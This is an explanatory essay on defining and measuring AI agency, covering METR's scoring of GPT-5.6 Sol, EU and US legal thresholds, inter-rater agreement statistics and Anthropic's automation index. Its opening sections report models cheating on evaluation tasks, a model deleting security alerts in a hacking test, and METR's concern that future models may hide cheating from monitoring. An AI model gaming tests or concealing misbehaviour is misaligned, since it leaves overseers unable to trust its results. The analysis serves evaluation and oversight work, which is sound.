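Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10, so its time horizon is probably shorter than 16 hours. If the testers discard the cheating attempts, the rate is 3 out of 6, and the horizon is about 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10, and the horizon is longer. Most of the information about a strong model comes from METR's longest tasks, so scoring a few cheating attempts differently can change the estimate a lot.

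Each of these rules has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure treats a model as unable to do a task it might have solved honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving it out avoids both mistakes, but here it removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Task and prompt wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

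The best rule depends partly on the danger being tested. An employer who wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure, but in a hacking test an unplanned shortcut may be the skill that matters. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off alarms, found a key in a log, deleted the alerts and then reached its target. An intruder who did the same on a company's network would have succeeded, but OpenAI treated the exposed key as an oversight in the test and removed it, after which the model failed the scenario.

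METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

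METR found the visible cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious misbehaviour. METR would worry more if future models cheated much less, since they might only have learned to hide it. METR's usual rule counts an undetected cheat as an honest success, so a model that became better at hiding its cheating would get a longer time horizon without becoming better at the tasks.

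## Legal definitions that must answer yes or no

METR could publish three time horizons for one model and let readers weigh them, but a court must answer yes or no when it decides whether a company should have filed a safety report. Judges can consider degree afterwards, for example when they fit a fine to the seriousness of an offence, but only once they have decided that there was an offence. The company also needs to be able to predict the court's answer.

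### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the costs of two ways of writing a law. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 90 km/h, whereas courts decide afterwards what a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" required. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right speed in advance, but standards usually cost more to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would decide and courts have to decide each case. When people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are also more likely to behave as lawmakers intend.

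Suppose that a rule costs *R* to create and a standard costs *S*, and that applying them to one case costs *r* and *s*. Leaving aside the cost of mistakes, the rule is cheaper overall when

*R* − *S* < *n*(*s* − *r*),

where *n* is the number of cases before the law needs replacing. If the rule costs €10 million to research and the standard €1 million, and each case costs €20,000 under the rule and €200,000 under the standard, the rule pays for itself after 50 cases. A definition of "AI system" could easily decide thousands. A definition meant only for the most capable models might decide a dozen or so a year, and the technology could make it obsolete before it reached 50.

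Rules also produce predictable errors. The speed limit forbids a careful driver to do 95 on an empty road and allows a reckless one to do 85 in fog. Kaplow calls such laws over- and underinclusive, and he separates this problem of detail from the question of when the law's content is set. A scoring scheme with ten criteria can still be a rule if the weights and cut-off are published in advance, and "no dangerous models" is a standard even though it is very simple. So a graded definition can be predictable in law if it has a cut-off.

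### What counts as an AI system in the EU

The European Union's AI Act applies to machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but a system either meets this definition or does not. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), autonomy is a necessary condition, and any reasonable degree of independence satisfies it. A program that waits for a person to type something is autonomous enough if it then produces an output that nobody specified exactly. The definition includes adaptiveness, meaning that a system learns while in use, only as something a system "may" have. A chat assistant and a driverless car therefore get the same answer. Their level of autonomy matters only later, when a provider decides how people should oversee the system.

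Almost any software meets the autonomy requirement, so the definition excludes software mainly by requiring that an AI system "infer" how to generate its outputs. It can do this using what it learned from data or by reasoning from knowledge that people encoded. The Commission gives examples of systems that meet this requirement and systems that don't.

| Inside the definition | Outside the definition |
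|---|---|
| A spam filter that learned from labelled emails | A database search for everyone who bought a product last month |
| Early medical programs that draw a diagnosis from experts' encoded knowledge | A chess program that searches through moves and judges positions by a fixed formula |
| A system that estimates energy use from patterns in meter readings and weather forecasts | A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average |
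| A robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error | Machine learning that predicts satellite traffic so that an operator can allocate bandwidth |

These reference cases settle the easy questions, but some pairs are hard to tell apart in principle. The medical program and the chess program both apply knowledge that people wrote down, and neither learned from data. The Commission even lists search methods among the techniques that can make software an AI system. The satellite example does use machine learning, but the Commission leaves it out because it only makes an established kind of optimisation more efficient. The Commission also treats many years of use as a sign that software falls outside the definition, but two programs that work the same way could differ in how long people have used them.

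The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says no complete list of examples is possible. The definition therefore requires a yes-or-no answer but is closer to what Kaplow calls a standard than a rule.

Uncertainty about whether software counts as an AI system often matters little, because the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The duties depend on further tests, such as whether the system has a high-risk use. The uncertainty matters much more to a company whose product would face duties if it counted as an AI system. One example is software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use, with a simple statistical method called logistic regression. The Commission excludes systems that improve or speed up "linear or logistic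 regression methods", but it is unclear whether this covers every product that uses such a method.

### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products, separately from AI systems. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the Commission's working test is whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and can generate text, audio, images or video. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a smaller version of a large model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did.

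Extra duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Developers often estimate this figure with the approximation

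*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the line. But the total also includes later work to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Another 2 × 10²⁴ operations of that kind would take it over.

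The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the reasoning behind the provision, calls training compute one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. The great advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas people may discover the full range of a model's abilities only after its release.

The recital also describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Like most definitions of "frontier", this standard changes as models improve, but the 10²⁵ threshold is fixed. As developers use more computing power, the presumption will cover more models that are far less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It had not done so by July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's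 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act.

### How the line and the list work together

A provider whose model meets the capability condition must tell the Commission within two weeks. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument must be about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's summary of the Commission's guidelines.

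The Commission can also act without the presumption, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It then makes an "overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the level of autonomy and the tools the model can use. The criteria have no stated weights. A provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

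| Invented model | Training operations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A wastefully trained model with mediocre abilities | 3 × 10²⁵ | The presumption applies, but the provider has a good argument against it |
| One of the best models of its year | 2 × 10²⁶ | The presumption applies, and an argument against it would probably fail |
| An efficient model with millions of users, able to operate a computer by itself | 8 × 10²⁴ | No presumption applies, but the Commission can designate the model |

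The compute threshold determines who has to do the persuading, but it doesn't decide any of these cases alone. A provider whose model is above the threshold must show why it is an exception, while the Commission must usually make the case for designating a model below it. This gives most providers a predictable rule and keeps a standard available to correct the rule's mistakes. Providers also have less reason to stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, because staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid classification. Nor does it create a presumption that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, so the model may have them even if nobody designates it.

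Case-by-case judgement leaves the efficient model's provider uncertain whether the Commission will designate the model. Suppose one model has 30 million users and no tools, and another has few users but runs software unattended. Because the criteria have no weights, nobody can calculate which the Commission would designate first. A fixed formula would be more predictable, but the regulator would have little evidence for its weights, and a developer could tune a model to score just under the cut-off. Case-by-case judgement is probably better for the few models involved.

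### Thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use training compute, but their threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, and they add a test of the developer's size. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model under either state's law.

| Law | Compute test | Size test for the fullest duties | Status in October 2026 |
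|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵, open to challenge | None | General-purpose model rules have applied since August 2025 |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | Signed, but not yet in effect |

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version measured a developer's size by its spending on computing power, with a threshold of $100 million. Spending is more closely related than revenue to what a company's models can do, but outsiders can check revenue more easily.

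A company's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its models are. If two companies train equally capable models with 2 × 10²⁶ operations each, and one earns $600 million a year and the other $400 million, SB 53 requires only the first to publish a safety framework. The second still has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents. It is reasonable to spare small firms the paperwork, but the revenue test also spares a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales.

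Unlike the EU rules, SB 53 doesn't let a developer exempt a model by showing that it is harmless, and it doesn't let state officials designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. This makes the law simpler to apply, but more dependent on the legislature to lower the threshold when more efficient training makes 10²⁶ too high.

### How the AI Act treats agents

"Agent" is not a legal category in the AI Act. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model enough to cover agents. A typical agent contains such a model and is itself an AI system, because it usually has an interface. Whether the Act applies to the chat assistant with search and a sealed workspace therefore does not depend on whether the assistant is an agent.

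A model's degree of agency can still matter under the Act. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it considers a designation under Annex XIII, and providers of models with systemic risk must take autonomous abilities into account when managing those risks. The Act's drafters use some of the same criteria as the agenticness schemes, but as evidence of whether a model poses systemic risk.

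An agent usually involves more than one regulated thing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) separates the model from the system built on it. Suppose a start-up uses another company's model to build an agent that screens job applicants, and a hotel chain uses the agent. The model's developer has the duties of a general-purpose model's provider, the start-up has those of a high-risk system's provider, and the hotel chain has those of a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. The high-risk duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

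*Mind The Gap* argues that this division of roles fails when a deployer takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. Distinguishing the model from the system partly answers this objection, since a hotel chain that did this would be both the provider and the deployer of its own system. But the distinction doesn't settle how to divide the blame when a flaw in the model and carelessly granted access cause damage together.

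The Commission calls its position preliminary. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that an earlier statement led people to ask whether agents always qualify as AI systems. *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" through their general-purpose elements. The words "mainly" and "typically" leave slight doubt about whether the Act covers every agent, and only a court can settle that definitively.

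### Would a Level 4 cut-off create a safe harbour?

*Mind The Gap* also objects to defining agentic AI as Levels 4 and 5, because that would exclude Level 3 agents. The danger is greater in a statute than in a catalogue, since avoiding a legal duty saves developers money. Suppose a law required an undo function for agents at or above Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the level at which the user only approves the agent's actions. A developer could have its agent ask the user for advice on its plan once a day, describe the user as a consultant, and claim Level 3, even though the agent would still have the same access to customer records.

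The objection is a good warning to people who draft laws, but it doesn't describe an existing law. *Mind The Gap* finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI, and none of the eleven definitions in its survey uses numbered levels. It also gives no source for its own scale, where Level 3 is a single model that plans and acts in several steps "without persistence". On Feng and colleagues' scale, the same system could be at almost any level, depending on what its user does. A statute that said "Level 4" without naming the scale would be unclear as well as easy to evade.

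The EU's data protection supervisor and a Commission report on the agentic AI market both use "agentic AI" only for systems of several co-ordinated agents. A law that copied this usage would exclude a single agent that could delete a company's database but might cover a harmless group of chatbots exchanging messages. Neither document currently creates a duty for anyone to avoid.

*Mind The Gap* proposes abandoning levels. It treats the step from chatbot to agent as a change in structure, in which software runs the model repeatedly, converts its text into commands, carries them out and feeds the results back. A test for this loop, like Willison's definition, is easy to apply but can't distinguish a chat assistant from an agent that runs servers unattended. The paper's proposed definition also requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree, but gives no scale for measuring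 it.

### Regulating uses and effects instead

A law can cover AI agents without using the word "agentic". Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* describes the AI Act as technology-neutral and risk-based, so the Act applies regardless of a system's architecture. A job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software has the same complaint whether the software ran once or in a loop. A category such as "software that decides who gets a job" is also likely to outlast any technical definition of an agent.

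This approach works less well for agents with no particular job, because the Act classifies many systems by their intended purpose. A company that gives an agent access to its bank account can foresee wrong payments without knowing which ones, so *Mind The Gap* goes too far when it argues that a developer can't foresee the steps an agent will choose. The harder case is an agent sold for "office work" that a customer then uses to screen job applicants. The Act can transfer the provider's duties to that customer, who probably knows far less than the seller about how the agent behaves.

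Some safeguards also make sense only for systems that act. A rule about undoing actions or approving payments has to identify those systems, and it can do so by naming the relevant ability, for example "can send money or delete records without a person's approval". An inspector could usually check this from the system's permissions, and a developer who wanted to avoid the rule would have to add an approval step, which is the rule's purpose. Grading could then determine how strict the duties are. The OECD suggests that policymakers could distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, area of use and scale of impact.

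### Who writes the working definition

Legislators leave "agentic" undefined, but buyers and officials still need some idea of what it means. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that industry is largely writing the first definitions. It compared leading firms' definitions on seven features, including memory, planning and the use of an LLM. Autonomy was the only feature all the definitions required, and the firms disagreed about what it covers. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey describes a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary agent.

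The comparison covers published definitions, so it doesn't show what sellers actually deliver. But it is easy to see how a defence ministry that orders "agentic capabilities" could receive a chatbot, or a system with more independence than it expected. CSIS makes three requests of the US government:

- Defence agencies should classify every new programme in which AI plans, acts or uses tools. NIST, the Defense Department's AI office and the White House budget office would write a common scheme.
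- Sellers should supply a capability sheet for each product, and testing should depend on what the sheet contains. Agents with high autonomy and access to critical systems would face realistic scenarios and simulated attacks.
- Oversight should cover the organisation as well as the software. Tests of models and certification of machines would continue, alongside studies of how an agent changes who makes decisions and who answers for them.

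The scheme would record where a system sits in a chain of decisions, what it can start without approval, whether it works with people or other agents, who is responsible for its actions, how earlier design choices shape its outputs, and which human routines it disrupts. This profile suits procurement better than criminal law, because a buyer can ask follow-up questions and write the answers into a contract. An official could record the approval rules as a simple tag, but describing the effect on human routines would take a paragraph and perhaps a few months of observation.

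CSIS's testing rule also requires a yes-or-no decision about whether autonomy is "high" enough for the harder tests. The seller fills in the first version of the sheet and has an obvious reason to choose a lower rating. Unless the government publishes the cut-off and checks the sheets itself, industry will go on writing the definition.

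## How far raters agree

A government that checks a seller's capability sheet needs officials who reach the same ratings from the same evidence. If one official rates a product's autonomy as high and another rates it as intermediate, the tests the product faces depend on which official rated it.

### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer, is easy to understand but can make raters look more reliable than they are. Two officials who label products at random, each calling 90 per cent of them agentic, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of them.

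Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative number.

The table shows two pairs of raters who each agree on 90 of 100 systems.

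| | Both say agentic | Both say not agentic | They differ | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater calls 90 agentic | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.82 | (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44 |
| Each rater calls 50 agentic | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.50 | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 |

Chance alone would give the first pair 82 agreements, and they exceeded that by 8 out of a possible 18. The second pair exceeded chance by 40 out of a possible 50. In the first sample, at least one rater called 15 systems non-agentic, but both raters did so for only 5 of them. In the second, both did so for 45 out of 55. The first pair's ratings would be a poor guide for an official who wants to exempt non-agentic products from a rule, even though the pair agreed on 90 per cent of systems.

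*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme case. If two raters each use one label 95 per cent of the time, they would agree on 90.5 per cent of cases by chance, so 90 per cent agreement is slightly worse than chance.

Kappa also has critics, who object that careful raters don't guess. Both pairs in the table disagreed about the same number of systems, and the first pair may have a low kappa only because its sample was full of obvious agents. Kappa therefore depends on both the raters and the sample, so a reader can't compare kappas from two studies without knowing how common each label was. Publishing the counts alongside kappa solves most of this problem.

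### Ordered levels and larger panels

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad, which suits a yes-or-no label better than a scale. Weighted kappa makes larger gaps count for more:

weighted *κ* = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ).

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of cases that the first rater put at level *i* and the second at level *j*, *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected there by chance, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of that disagreement. A common choice of weight is (*i* − *j*)², which counts a gap of two levels four times as much as a gap of one.

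Suppose two pairs of raters use a three-level autonomy scale. Each rater puts 30 systems at the lowest level, 40 in the middle and 30 at the highest, and each pair agrees on 80 of the 100 systems. Ordinary kappa is 0.70 for both pairs. Weighted kappa is 0.83 for the first pair, whose 20 disagreements are all between neighbouring levels, but 0.33 for the second, whose 20 are all between the lowest and the highest. The weights assume that the steps between levels are equal, as does adding up levels.

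Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if some of them skip some cases:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same case, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. For yes-or-no labels, disagreement is 1 if the two ratings differ and 0 if they match. For levels it can depend on the size of the gap.

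Researchers often describe kappa with the bands that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. The usual standards for alpha are stricter, requiring 0.8 for good agreement and at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions. A value of 0.65 would be "substantial" by the first standard but too low by the second. For a label that raters apply to half of the cases, 0.8 means that two raters disagree on one case in ten, and 0.667 means they disagree on one in six. Disagreement on one case in six may be tolerable in a market survey, but not when a company's legal duties depend on the label.

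### Ratings of autonomy and agency

The following studies each rated something narrower than agenticness as a whole, so none of them tests a full agenticness scale.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 systems, with 45 fields for each, or 1,350 in all. Seven of its compilers filled in the fields, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. The annotators found discrepancies in 37 fields, or 2.7 per cent, and settled them by discussion.

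That rate is low, but it is weak evidence of agreement about autonomy, and it isn't corrected for chance. Many of the fields hold plain facts, such as a release date or a price. Only a few require the sort of judgement that an agenticness scale does, and the reviewers could have disputed the autonomy level of all 30 systems without taking the overall rate above 3 per cent. Reviewers are also more likely to accept an existing entry than to reach the same answer alone.

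Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues report much stronger agreement about autonomy levels in *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026). They asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work, and placed the written answers on a five-level scale. At level 1 AI does nothing, at level 2 it only makes suggestions, at level 3 its work takes effect once a person approves it, at level 4 it acts unless a person objects, and at level 5 it acts alone. Three AI models from different companies classified every answer by majority vote. Two researchers then independently classified the answers of 67 developers. Alpha across the two researchers and the AI panel was 0.93.

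The raters read short survey answers about how much autonomy a developer would accept. They didn't have to work out what a product can do or reconcile its manual with its logs. The AI models also followed a fixed sequence of tests, with lists of phrases that signal approval, refusal and so on. One of the two researchers had no part in designing that procedure, which makes the result more convincing, but the agreement still shows only that people can sort such answers consistently.

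*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower agreement about "agency" in chatbot messages. It defined agency as the capacity to set goals explicitly, act deliberately and produce noticeable outcomes. Raters decided whether a message claimed that capacity for its writer, so a chatbot that described its plans as if it could carry them out would count even if it could only chat. The 37 professional raters read 924 exchanges, with three raters for each, and answered yes or no for 13 such cues. The table shows five of them.

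| Cue in the message | Average agreement, % | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Personal history, such as childhood memories | 87 | 0.62 |
| Physical movement | 84 | 0.55 |
| Agency | 72 | 0.25 |
| Empathy with the user | 56 | 0.11 |
| Explicit friendship or romance with the user | 96 | 0.10 |

The last two cues have almost the same alpha, although their percentage agreement differs by 40 points. Raters split nearly evenly on whether empathy was present, so 56 per cent agreement is only a little better than chance. They rarely saw an explicit claim of friendship or romance (about one rating in 40, judging by the figures), so nearly all their agreement was that there was no such claim. The low alpha means that when one rater did see one, the others usually didn't.

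In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three trained annotators independently read a record of 56 actions that a Claude agent took while fixing a bug in astronomy software. For each action, they decided whether somebody should have told the agent to pause, reflect or clarify what it was doing, a judgement that human supervisors of agents have to make.

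The annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, which makes 29 flags among 168 ratings. Six actions got two flags, 17 got one and none got all three, so the annotators disagreed about 23 actions. When three raters split, two of the three possible pairs disagree. The calculation is therefore:

- *D*ₒ = (23 × 2/3) / 56 = 0.2738
- *D*ₑ = (2 × 29 × 139) / (168 × 167) = 0.2874
- *α* = 1 − 0.2738 / 0.2874 = 0.047

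Raw agreement was 73 per cent, slightly higher than for agency in the chatbot study, but most of it came from actions that nobody wanted to interrupt. The best pair of annotators had a kappa of 0.35, and the worst pair agreed less often than expected by chance.

This was one run of one agent, so the exact figure could easily differ for another run or agent. The scoring is also strict. If one annotator would stop the agent at action 42 and another at action 44, they count as disagreeing twice, though a supervisor might regard these as the same decision. Even so, a company that requires "human intervention when needed" shouldn't assume that its supervisors will intervene at the same moments.

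### Disagreement despite a checklist

Psychiatrists have much more experience than AI researchers with written criteria. Their main diagnostic manual, the DSM, lists criteria for each disorder, partly because agreement between clinicians had been poor. In field trials of the fifth edition, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, still ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, as Jafari, Rust and colleagues note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). If half of the patients had a disorder, a kappa of 0.20 would mean that two clinicians agreed on 60 patients in 100, compared with 50 by chance, and a kappa of 0.78 would mean that they agreed on 89.

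A checklist can leave this much disagreement because each item requires judgement. The DSM-5 diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, and the list includes degree words such as "markedly" and "nearly every day". If two clinicians agree about each symptom 90 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree about all nine for 39 per cent of patients (0.9⁹). Many of the differences won't change the diagnosis, but a single one can if the patient is near the cut-off. An agenticness checklist with nine criteria would have the same problem.

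Jafari and colleagues found even lower agreement among three certified psychiatrists, who scored 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. The psychiatrists used a shared rubric and had calibrated their scoring on it. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores due to real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

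Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each described a coherent approach, so random carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. A reply that immediately sends someone to a crisis line might look responsible to the first and alienating to the second. Three raters are too few to show how common each approach is, but they do show that people with the same training and rubric can still give different ratings.

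### AI models as raters

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters, because a model can score thousands of cases cheaply. But a model may rate the same case differently on a second try, since most chatbots choose each word partly at random.

Haldar and Hockenmaier gave three models the same cases three times, with identical instructions and settings. In one task, the models judged whether a summary was faithful to a news article. In another, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie. The table gives each model's alpha across its own three runs.

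| Model | Faithful summary? | Better conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61 per cent of the conversations. These models are well behind today's best, and the gap between Llama and Qwen suggests that newer models may be more consistent. But all three models did worse on the more subjective task, choosing the better conversation, than on checking a summary. Rating agenticness is probably closer to the subjective task.

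Switching off a model's randomness makes its ratings repeatable, but doesn't make them correct. On the summaries, Qwen 3's balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) was 79.4 per cent in a typical single run and 79.2 per cent with the randomness off. Taking the majority of three ordinary runs raised it to 80.6 per cent. Modgil's study includes a more extreme example of ratings that were consistent but not useful. A small model, gpt-5.4-mini, judged all 56 actions with the annotators' rubric and never recommended any kind of interruption.

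Agreement with human raters is a better test, but only if the raters agree with each other. Ibrahim and colleagues found that AI judges generally matched individual human raters about as often as the humans matched one another. The alpha among human raters was only 0.25 for agency, so a model could match them that often without being a reliable judge of agency.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models applied their own understanding of a criterion instead of the definition in their instructions, and mixed up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. A model that rates agents might similarly give a system high marks for autonomy because its planning is impressive. Repeating the rating wouldn't reveal the mistake if the model made it every time.

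### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The ratings use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale's main levels. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3 it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it works with no person involved.

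By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how the tasks had been done and how much AI had contributed. Separate Claude graders assigned the levels, so they were judging the work of their own model family from written records.

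The 26 per cent figure depends on how accurately the graders separated AL3 from AL4, because they placed almost two-thirds of the work at AL3. Suppose the true shares were 20 per cent at AL4 and 70 per cent at AL3. If the graders wrongly promoted a tenth of the AL3 work and wrongly demoted a twentieth of the AL4 work, they would report 20 + 7 − 1 = 26 per cent at AL4. That is almost a third more than the true share, even though most raters would consider those error rates good.

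The rise since February is harder to attribute to grading error. If the same graders used the same method for both months and consistently graded AL3 work too high, February's figure should also have been above 1 per cent, unless very little work was at AL3 then. A change in record-keeping could still distort the comparison, for example if Claude now writes more of the records and describes its own part in more detail.

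Using separate graders protects against some errors, since the model that investigates a task doesn't grade its own conclusions. It protects less against errors that all Claude models share, which is why Choudhuri and colleagues chose models from three companies.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of standard methods. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor metrics like the 26% figure, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The most useful thing these evaluators could do is have engineers rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers. With 300 tasks, the engineers' estimate of the AL4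 share would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and comparing their ratings with Claude's would show how often they disagree about AL3 and AL4.

METR separately reviewed Anthropic's progress, using internal data from mid-August to late October and interviews with staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI assistance explained much of the speedup. This fits a large rise in Claude's contribution. But progress could double whether Claude leads 15 per cent of the work or 35 per cent, so the estimate can't replace a second rating of the tasks.

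### What raises agreement

Examples help most when they show where a criterion stops applying. Ibrahim and colleagues told their human raters that "I love going on walks with my dad" implies the writer has a father and can walk, while praising someone else's plan to walk with his father implies neither. In pilot tests with the AI judges, they found that giving examples both for and against a cue led to more false positives, while giving only examples against it made the labels more precise. Anchoring vignettes, fixed descriptions that every rater scores, can correct for a psychiatrist who is consistently harsh, but not for two psychiatrists who rank the same replies in different orders.

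Giving raters the same evidence removes disagreements that have nothing to do with the criterion. Two engineers who agree about what autonomy means may still rate a product differently if one has read its manual and the other has watched it work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* archived the web pages it relied on, so a reviewer could check an entry against its source.

Training can greatly change a rater's answers. One of Modgil's annotators first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, apparently because they were describing each step instead of looking for problems. After a clearer briefing, the same person marked 13, but agreement about clarification remained worse than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe a more successful second round, in which experts' kappa on a set of news summaries rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The experts may have corrected their mistakes, or some may have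 deferred to others, and we can't tell which from kappa alone.

Adjudication, in which raters discuss a disputed case or a third person decides it, produces the single answer a scheme requires. It doesn't make the original ratings more reliable, so a study should calculate its agreement coefficient from the ratings made before adjudication.

Averaging more raters also helps if their disagreements are random. When a single rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

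*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.25, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.50, and the average of twelve has a reliability of 0.80. The formula is misleading when raters belong to different schools of thought, as the psychiatrists did. A panel of twelve would then produce a steady average, but that average would depend on how many of its members were safety-first.

### Agreement by narrowing the question

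Asking raters an easier question is the surest way to make them agree. In the chatbot study, alpha was 0.62 for personal history and 0.25 for agency, probably because a childhood memory is easier to recognise than a deliberate purpose. If Ibrahim and colleagues had limited agency to messages containing the words "my goal is", raters would have agreed almost perfectly but missed a chatbot that wrote "I've decided to get you out of that job".

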